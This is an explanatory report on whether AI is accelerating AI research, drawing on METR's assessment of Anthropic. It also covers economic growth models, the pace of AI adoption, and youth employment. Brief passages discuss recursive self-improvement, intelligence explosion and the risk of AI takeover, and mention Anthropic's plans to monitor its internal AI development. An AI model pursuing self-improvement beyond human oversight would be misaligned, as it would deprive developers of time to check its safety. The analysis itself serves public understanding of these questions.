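Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Developers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but some improvements show their full value only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers use a lot of computing power than when they use little.

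The computing power needed to run AI researchers matters for the same reason. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and today's models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a day. That is enough for the equivalent of 20 million researchers, assuming that AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than today's models. If it needed 100 times as many tokens, there would be only enough for 200,000, and the chips used to run them would be unavailable for experiments.

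Data may be less of an obstacle in AI research than elsewhere. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, however, models can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research has many tasks that can be checked this way, but biology has fewer, so an AI system that improved quickly at AI research might improve much more slowly at designing drugs.

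There is hardly any direct evidence about the remaining two. In a theoretical model of software and hardware, Davidson and three co-authors found that automation could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks were hard to automate, provided it advanced fast enough. Nobody has measured which tasks will be hard to automate. Training runs can take three months or more, and more AI researchers would not obviously shorten them. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much.

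### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence about what is happening now is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR researchers examined Anthropic's training records, staff surveys and the test scores of unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the study at length. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

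METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the estimate is higher than the 1.7-fold acceleration Anthropic had reported earlier because it includes newer models that the company has not released. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Public models alone would have shown weaker signs of acceleration.

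METR interprets the figure of 1.9 cautiously. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The index concentrates on work that is easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, making its recent growth look more impressive. METR adds that the estimate may instead be too low, partly because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated how much new models could do in practice.

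### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If METR means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of about twice as fast.

Other causes of faster progress are harder to rule out. The research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, long before AI did much AI research. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on three measures of capability but none on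 a fourth. A new training method can therefore speed up progress without AI helping with the research, and whether the acceleration shows up depends on the test used.

METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez argues that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. This is reasonable, but a year is a short time to rule out the gradual effects of a new method.

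Estimates of how much AI raises individual productivity vary too much to be of much help. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive, because the company was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. By October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model were estimating in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive.

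METR treats those polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a programmer who finishes a task 12 times as fast may then spend hours waiting for an experiment. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

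Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any information that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been removed, and warned that the public would have to trust METR's judgement far more than is ideal. METR and Anthropic researchers were also unsure how to fit the evidence together.

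Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised an analysis by Anthropic "in the coming weeks". That analysis would be useful, but it could not replace evidence that independent researchers could examine.

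### A safety threshold

The size of the acceleration matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez reports that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

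In documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. This is plausible, but METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks while the threshold concerns overall progress, and the interval around 1.9 includes values well below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier date, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

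### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

METR's result does not measure r. In the growth model, if λ were 1, assistance that doubled research labour would double the growth rate, whatever the value of β. The value of β, and so of r, would matter later, when AI had no human tasks left to take over and further progress depended on better AI alone. METR was told that AI still speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

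Anthropic is also still adding computing power, even if that does not explain the acceleration. Suppose growth in compute used to account for half of all progress and has continued at the same rate. For total progress to double, software would have to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Even such a large speed-up would not show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

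*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, examines when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues cite it for the conclusion that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. METR published a summary of the paper on 22 July, more than three months before its study of Anthropic. The two studies are compatible, since a company can double its speed while still depending on more chips and on people to direct the work.

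Evidence from OpenAI looks less dramatic. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam judged that results on tasks from the company's own research were flat. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some OpenAI debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. This evidence also came before METR's report and concerns a different company, so it doesn't contradict the figure of 1.9. But it supports METR's warning about its own index. If models improve quickly on tasks with clear answers and slowly on the messier parts of research, the index will exaggerate how close AI is to doing research alone.

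METR found no evidence that limits in algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, according to thezvi.

Some forecasts go much further. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi, extrapolated the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research and projected near-complete automation by the end of 2027. These extrapolations show how soon the question could become urgent, but they aren't strong evidence that it will, because they extend a short trend at one company through the stage where diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks would matter most.

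Several people who follow the subject closely had expected a smaller effect. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's own team had not expected a large one. METR had reasoned that diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would make a marked acceleration unlikely unless some other input grew enormously. The study is therefore good evidence that AI now contributes substantially to AI research, but much weaker evidence about whether the process could run on its own.

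### What a faster laboratory would change

In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, faster progress inside Anthropic does not remove outside limits such as clinical trials. The form of the acceleration also fits Narayanan's expectation that early self-improvement would mainly help with qualities a computer can check. But he and Kapoor have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. An acceleration that continued after full automation would test their thesis much more severely than a one-off doubling would.

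Progress could also remain fast for a long time without an explosion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more chips, which speed up research even if r is below 1. This loop is slower than a software-only loop because companies have to build the chips and data centres, and it depends on customers continuing to buy the products.

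The economics writer Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that steady progress may be as dangerous as an explosion. This seems right for dangers that begin once AI reaches a certain level of capability. If progress settled at twice its old speed and never accelerated again, a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon would arrive in two years instead of four. Health authorities would have half as long to prepare, whatever the value of r.

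Whether AI progress accelerates matters more for the risk of AI takeover. Rodriguez points out that in an intelligence explosion, each new model would arrive sooner than the last, leaving developers less time to check whether it was safe.

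## How fast does capability become economic change?

Faster AI research changes the economy only when people use the resulting models. So far, AI systems work almost entirely on computers. One way to estimate their potential economic effect is to suppose that AI learns to do every job a person can do from home, but nothing that requires a body.

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified every American occupation and found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. These jobs usually pay more, so they account for 46% of wages. Dingel and Neiman see 37% as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*. They also found the share is lower in poorer countries.

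### Ten times as much remote work

A simple production function combines remote work (R) with all other work (N):

Y = [0.46 R^ρ + 0.54 N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, and R and N both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one kind of work with the other. If σ is 2 and remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, firms increase their ratio of remote to other work by about 2%.

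Suppose AI makes R ten times as large while people do as much other work as before. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to about 1.7 times its old level (1 / (0.46/10 + 0.54)). If σ is 1, the formula becomes R^0.46 × N^0.54, and output rises to 2.9 times its old level.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the remote work | Output with 100 times the remote work | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
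| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 2.9 times | 8.3 times | None |
| 2 | 4.0 times | 26 times | None |

If a hospital could get ten times as much work done remotely, it could plan every treatment and write every letter immediately, but it would still have the same number of nurses. Extra planning would soon become worthless unless it could replace nursing, perhaps because better monitoring keeps patients out of hospital. In that case, the same nurses could serve far more people.

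In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett uses farming and textiles to show that an industry can shrink or grow in economic importance as it becomes more productive. Machines made farming much more productive, but people did not want ever more food, so farming shrank to 1–2% of the American economy. Powered looms also made British textile production far more efficient, but the industry grew in importance.

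The 46% figure is a share of wages, but a production function for the whole economy uses a share of output. Workers' pay is about 60% of American output, so jobs that people can do from home account for roughly 28% of output. With that share, ten times as much remote work multiplies output by 1.3, 1.9 or 2.6 for elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2. The larger numbers in the table would apply only after companies had built enough machines and buildings to match the extra work.

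### Is in-person work a bottleneck?

Barnett thinks the elasticity is high. He had a language model label the tasks in a large American database of occupations, and it classified 34% of them as remote. He then modeled what would happen if there were 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers. The American economy would double with an elasticity of 0.5, which he considers too pessimistic, and grow more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10.

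Part of the doubling comes from Barnett's assumption that half of the remote workers displaced by AI move into in-person work. If none of them did, output could rise to at most about 1.5 times its original level (1 / 0.66) at an elasticity of 0.5.

His main evidence comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers moved their work home in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones. Most were between 1 and 3, but the true value might be closer to 4 because researchers seem more likely to publish low estimates.

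The pandemic is weak evidence for a high elasticity of substitution. An accountant who works from home is still doing accounting, so the shift to remote work doesn't show that accounting can replace nursing. It may only show that people can do more jobs remotely than anyone had assumed. Barnett accepts this possibility and replies that automation would have a very large effect either way. But a larger share of remote work would raise output much less than a higher elasticity would. Even if remote work made up 60% of the economy, an elasticity of 0.5 would limit output to 2.5 times its current level.

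*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes tasks as "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit how much the whole economy can produce. It uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, where a lower number means that one task can less easily replace another. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work with unlimited productivity, and that work made up a third of the economy, output would rise by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3 and more than triple at 0.75.

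This disagreement is partly about what the elasticity describes. Barnett's applies to two broad kinds of work, while Jones and Tonetti's applies to all the separate tasks in the economy. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can't replace each other during an operation, but over ten years a country might need fewer operations because drugs improve. So the elasticity is probably low at first and higher once people have had time to reorganise.

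MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding is about a third of a developer's work, as Narayanan says, an elasticity of 0.5 would turn 2.8 times as much coding into about 1.3 times as many releases. The comparison is rough because releases vary in size, but it suggests that testing, reviewing and deciding what to build were bottlenecks, even in a job that people can do entirely from home.

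### From a single gain to faster growth

The calculations so far give a one-off rise in output. For growth to keep speeding up, a richer economy with more AI must also produce better technology, which then automates more work.

Early estimates left this loop out. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that over the next decade AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines don't explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, these rates would raise productivity by about 1% and 7%, respectively. Both estimates predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so Acemoglu's figure is now mostly of historical interest.

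Jones and Tonetti make a more up-to-date cautious case because their simulations include the loop. They first estimated that 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Machines improve much faster than people do, so the gain comes from moving more tasks to machines. To find out which tasks firms had automated each year, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a method they call "heroic".

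In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth. In a second, faster simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast simulation does not describe the present, because it starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual American rate.

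Jones accepts that AI capability will keep growing rapidly but expects only a modest effect on economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones will consider. Economic theory can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how soon AI can do the tasks it can't yet do.

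### Explosive growth and robots

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive when world output in a year is at least 30% above its previous peak. They think the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century are about even.

Their argument starts from a change in what limits production. A company can order more machines, but it can't order more people. If AI could replace human labour, investment would increase the workforce as well as the stock of machines. More output would pay for more of both, and for more research. In a simplified form of their model:

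Y = A K^b

A is the level of technology. K is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers, and b measures how much output rises when K does. Growth accelerates without limit if r + b is greater than 1, where r is the returns to research effort. For the American economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, well below the estimates for AI software. At that value, better technology alone would not keep growth accelerating; b must also be above 0.68, which means that doubling the machines and AI workers must raise output by at least 60% (2^0.68 ≈ 1.6).

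Suppose AI did all the remote work and people still did everything else. In-person jobs account for 54% of wages, or about 32% of output. If the elasticity were 1, b would be at most 0.68, almost exactly at the threshold. If it were below 1, in-person work would eventually stop the acceleration. If robots could do the in-person work too, b could approach 1 and the economy would pass the threshold easily, unless land, energy or another input that people can't quickly increase ran short.

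Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could be explosive without any improvement in technology if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate that the computing needed to match one human worker would cost about $15,000, assuming that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain. At that price, their model gives growth of 30% a year if the economy saves about 20% of its output, as Western countries often have.

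The $15,000 does not include a robot. If each AI worker also needed one, at an invented price of $30,000, the economy would have to save about 43% of its output to grow that fast. Only some AI workers would need robots, so the required saving rate might be lower. But the example shows that cheap computing does not make physical labour cheap.

Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do every task, but it gets there more slowly because the last human tasks hold back the rest of the economy for decades. In its review of recent theory, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes an exception, a model of linked industries that allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

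### What companies have done so far

AI could not yet do most remote jobs in late 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Teichmann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on remote work projects from many industries, and the best agent automated 2.5% of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is a baseline but a poor guide to what AI can do now.

Estimates of AI adoption by companies vary widely depending on who is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, in which 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one part of their business. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the adoption rate was 50–60%. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing.

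A study from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that about 70% of firms in four countries used AI, according to IP Carrier's *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026). More than two thirds of top executives used it regularly, but their average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Over 80% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or number of employees in the previous three years. Executives may miss small gains, and three years is a short time, but many would probably have noticed a large effect.

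McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That figure doesn't measure the size of the gains, so it could hide larger benefits among companies that were already ahead.

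### Fast by one count and slow by another

People who say that AI is spreading faster than almost any earlier technology usually count users. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* makes this case, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than Instagram and Netflix, which took years. By May 2026, 62% of Americans said they used generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*.

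In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that it is unfair to compare ChatGPT's early growth with that of social networks and Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are useful only once other people have joined, and Netflix required a subscription. ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

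That last example also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. When GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically without people having to learn anything or change their habits. Some slow adoption therefore comes from poor product design, which a developer can fix much faster than a government can change a law.

Adoption looks slower when measured by hours of use. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, estimated that using AI for 0.5–3.5% of working hours would raise labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, figures that Narayanan cited in a World Bank presentation. This in effect assumes that people get 25% more done in each hour they use AI. Even the higher estimate would be easy to miss in national statistics. But the data on hours come from 2024, when workers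 mostly asked chatbots questions and had few agents that could work for hours on their own.

Revenue is evidence for the opposite view. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because companies are unlikely to keep paying for something useless. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, though he doubts it can sustain that pace. Reuters reported that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August.

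This combined revenue is still only about 0.1% of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion a year. If it tripled every year, it would reach roughly a tenth of today's world output in a little over four years. Chip shortages could end that growth long before then, and some of the revenue would replace what customers now spend on other software.

Productivity statistics are the hardest to interpret, because whether they suggest an AI boom depends on the period measured. American output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But output per hour was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, and had grown by an average of 2.0% a year since the end of 2019, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor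 Costs Fell* measures from 2023 and finds growth of 2.7% a year, well above the previous trend.

The timing doesn't fit AI very well as an explanation either. US productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to Trading Economics' *US Q3 Productivity Growth Confirmed at 2-Year High* (2026), so growth slowed while more people were using better AI. Many other things affect productivity from year to year, so these figures can't rule out a contribution from AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the economy-wide evidence as "early and mixed", although researchers can measure gains in narrow tasks. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in national data.

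Both sides can be right about adoption. People have tried AI unusually quickly and AI companies' sales have grown very fast, but the working day and productivity figures have changed much less.

### Why the change could come in bursts

The slow start is less reassuring because benefits may not rise in step with capability. In the theory set out in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a firm saves most when AI can do several consecutive steps without handing work back to a person. Suppose an insurer handles a claim in five steps and AI can do all except the third. Someone still has to read the file, do the third step and pass the claim on. Once AI can do that step too, it can process the whole claim without a person, so a small improvement in the model brings a large saving.

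On his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith similarly argues that firms adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to be worth the cost, after which productivity in that industry rises very quickly for a short time. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines. National productivity could still rise smoothly if industries reach this point in different years, but it could jump if a new model makes AI worthwhile in many industries at once.

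This weakens forecasts based only on past adoption. If a survey shows that most firms gain nothing from AI, we can't tell from it which firms are far from the threshold and which are one reliable model away. The slower kind of bottleneck remains, though. A court that hears cases on fixed dates won't hear them sooner even if lawyers can prepare them faster.

### How far an economy could change without robots

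Remote work accounts for 28% of American output. If AI increased it tenfold over a decade, the effect on growth would depend on how easily remote work can substitute for other work. Annual growth would rise by 3 percentage points at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, by 7 points at 1 and by 10 points at 2. The smallest increase would roughly double today's growth rate, and the other two would make growth faster than any rich country has sustained in modern times. The gains would be smaller in poorer countries, where fewer jobs are remote.

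The lower half of this range seems more likely for the first decade, because the software evidence fits an elasticity of about 0.5 and firms would have had little time to reorganise. AI that improved only non-physical work could therefore make a country perhaps a third to nine tenths richer, and transform banking, law, entertainment and research. It could not keep doubling the economy every few years unless it also made physical work more productive, through robots or inventions that let people do more with their hands.

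AI could also become dangerous quickly even if it raises economic growth slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Automating software brings only a small gain while other tasks hold the economy back, but one person who uses that software to disable the financial system could stop much of the economy at once.

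## What the pace of adoption does to jobs

If AI reduces the demand for an occupation slowly enough, employers can shrink it without dismissing anyone. Some workers retire or change careers every year, and employers can leave those jobs unfilled. This instead hurts the people who would otherwise have filled them.

Suppose an occupation employs one million people and 4% of them leave each year. While demand is steady, employers hire 40,000 replacements a year. If demand falls by 3% a year, they need 30,000 fewer people, so they hire only 10,000. Hiring drops by three quarters, although nobody loses a job. If demand falls by 10% a year, employers need 100,000 fewer people, so even if they replace none of the 40,000 who leave, they have to dismiss another 60,000.

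An occupation that shrinks by 3% a year would be 26% smaller after ten years (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74). The table compares this with an occupation that shrinks by 26% in the first year and then stays the same size.

| | No decline | 26% decline over ten years | 26% decline in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed after ten years | 1,000,000 | 737,000 | 737,000 |
| People dismissed | 0 | 0 | 223,000 |
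| People hired over ten years | 400,000 | 88,000 | 265,000 |

The slow decline protects everyone who already has a job, but employers hire only a third as many people during it as they do after the sudden decline. The difference for newcomers would be smaller in practice, because some of the workers dismissed in the sudden decline would compete with them for the openings. People also leave their jobs less often when few employers are hiring, and if only 3% left each year, a 3% annual decline would end hiring.

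Freelancers don't have this protection, because a client can stop ordering work at any time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is closing off entry-level jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. The study divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could affect, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

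Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

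As in the slow version of the attrition example, employers hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI but did not dismiss more of them. The study's best evidence that AI is part of the cause is that the declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

The 19% gap exaggerates how much work young people have lost. Someone who can't find a job as a programmer may become a sales assistant, which lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group. Total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%.

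Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. One reason for caution is that the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates may be struggling for other reasons. For example, Conversable Economist (2026) suggests that students who were at school or college during the pandemic may have learned less. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so accounting for education could hide part of its effect.

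The payroll data also differ from national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The case that young people are losing ground in office work is therefore fairly strong, but the data do not justify applying the 19% figure to the whole economy.

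### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI can affect can also be done from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that studies of AI may therefore be measuring the effects of remote work. When people work remotely, managers find it harder to supervise beginners, and beginners learn less from their colleagues, so firms may prefer to hire experienced workers.

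The study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In separate analyses, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. In a combined analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

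The timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found barely shrinks when they account for remote work. It also appears in jobs that people usually can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as their own data allowed and still found that exposure to AI predicted a lower share of young people among new hires. The disagreement may therefore come from the data, since Brynjolfsson's team used payrolls while Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson's team also defined "junior" by age, while Lambert and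 Schindler defined it by the kind of position.

Neither study has data on which jobs firms gave to AI. Lambert and Schindler measure only the balance between junior and senior hiring, so they could miss an effect if AI reduced both. Their data also end in 2025, before companies had much experience with the latest agents. Remote work may also have made junior jobs easier for AI to do. Deming argues that it broke them into routine tasks that computers can process. If he is right, it may not make much sense to estimate the effect of each cause separately.

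### What unemployment figures can show

The national unemployment rate does not show mass job loss. It fell to 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but retirements and the government's immigration crackdown have reduced the number of people looking for work. Some economists think almost no new jobs are now needed to keep unemployment steady.

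Only people seeking work count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can be low because others have given up looking. The labour force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). But the number of people outside the labour force who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million. This suggests that discouraged workers were not the main reason for that month's low rate.

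Recent graduates are doing worse. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and 42% of those with jobs were underemployed, meaning their work doesn't usually require a degree, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Employers were less gloomy in the spring, when they expected to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before, although the previous autumn they had expected to hire fewer.

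Several analysts doubt that AI explains the graduates' difficulties. Employ America notes that recent graduates had been losing ground for years before September 2023, when only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) found that unemployment had also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. According to The Daily Upside, the New York Fed attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work.

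These are good reasons not to blame AI for the whole rise, but the unemployment rate is a poor measure of the kind of damage in the attrition example. A graduate who wanted to be an accountant and now works in a café counts as employed. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), Dominski and Lee found that employment in occupations exposed to AI fell among young workers without degrees, while the number of graduates in those occupations rose. If employers are choosing graduates for jobs that once went to people without degrees, graduate unemployment could stay fairly low while people without degrees lose access to office work.

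### Forecasts of rapid job loss

The most prominent warning came from Amodei, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The same month, an Oxford Economics report offered what its author called "some of the first evidence" that AI was eliminating such jobs, according to Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025).

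Eighteen months later, the early end of Amodei's range has passed, and unemployment has not come close to 10%. His forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true. With a labour force of 170.5 million, 10% unemployment would mean about 17 million people out of work, compared with 6.9 million in November. To reach that level by May 2030, the number would have to rise by about 240,000 a month for three and a half years.

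The forecast for entry-level jobs is closer to what has happened, but still far from it. If the gap in the ADP data kept widening by about four points a year, it would not reach 50% until 2033 or 2034. The gap may not grow at a steady rate, because firms could suddenly replace many more people once AI becomes reliable enough to do whole jobs. In their reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan consider rapid and widespread displacement unlikely because organisations change too slowly. So far the national figures fit their view better than Amodei's.

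Near-term forecasts are milder. The Los Angeles Times reported that Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expected American employers to add 50,000 jobs a month in the first half of 2027, down from an average of about 70,000 in 2026. He attributed part of the slowdown to companies using AI for work people had done. The newspaper also described Bartesian, a cocktail machine company that uses AI to do without some senior executives and hires more junior staff. This is only one company, but it shows that AI need not always hurt beginners most.

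### Small nationally, severe locally

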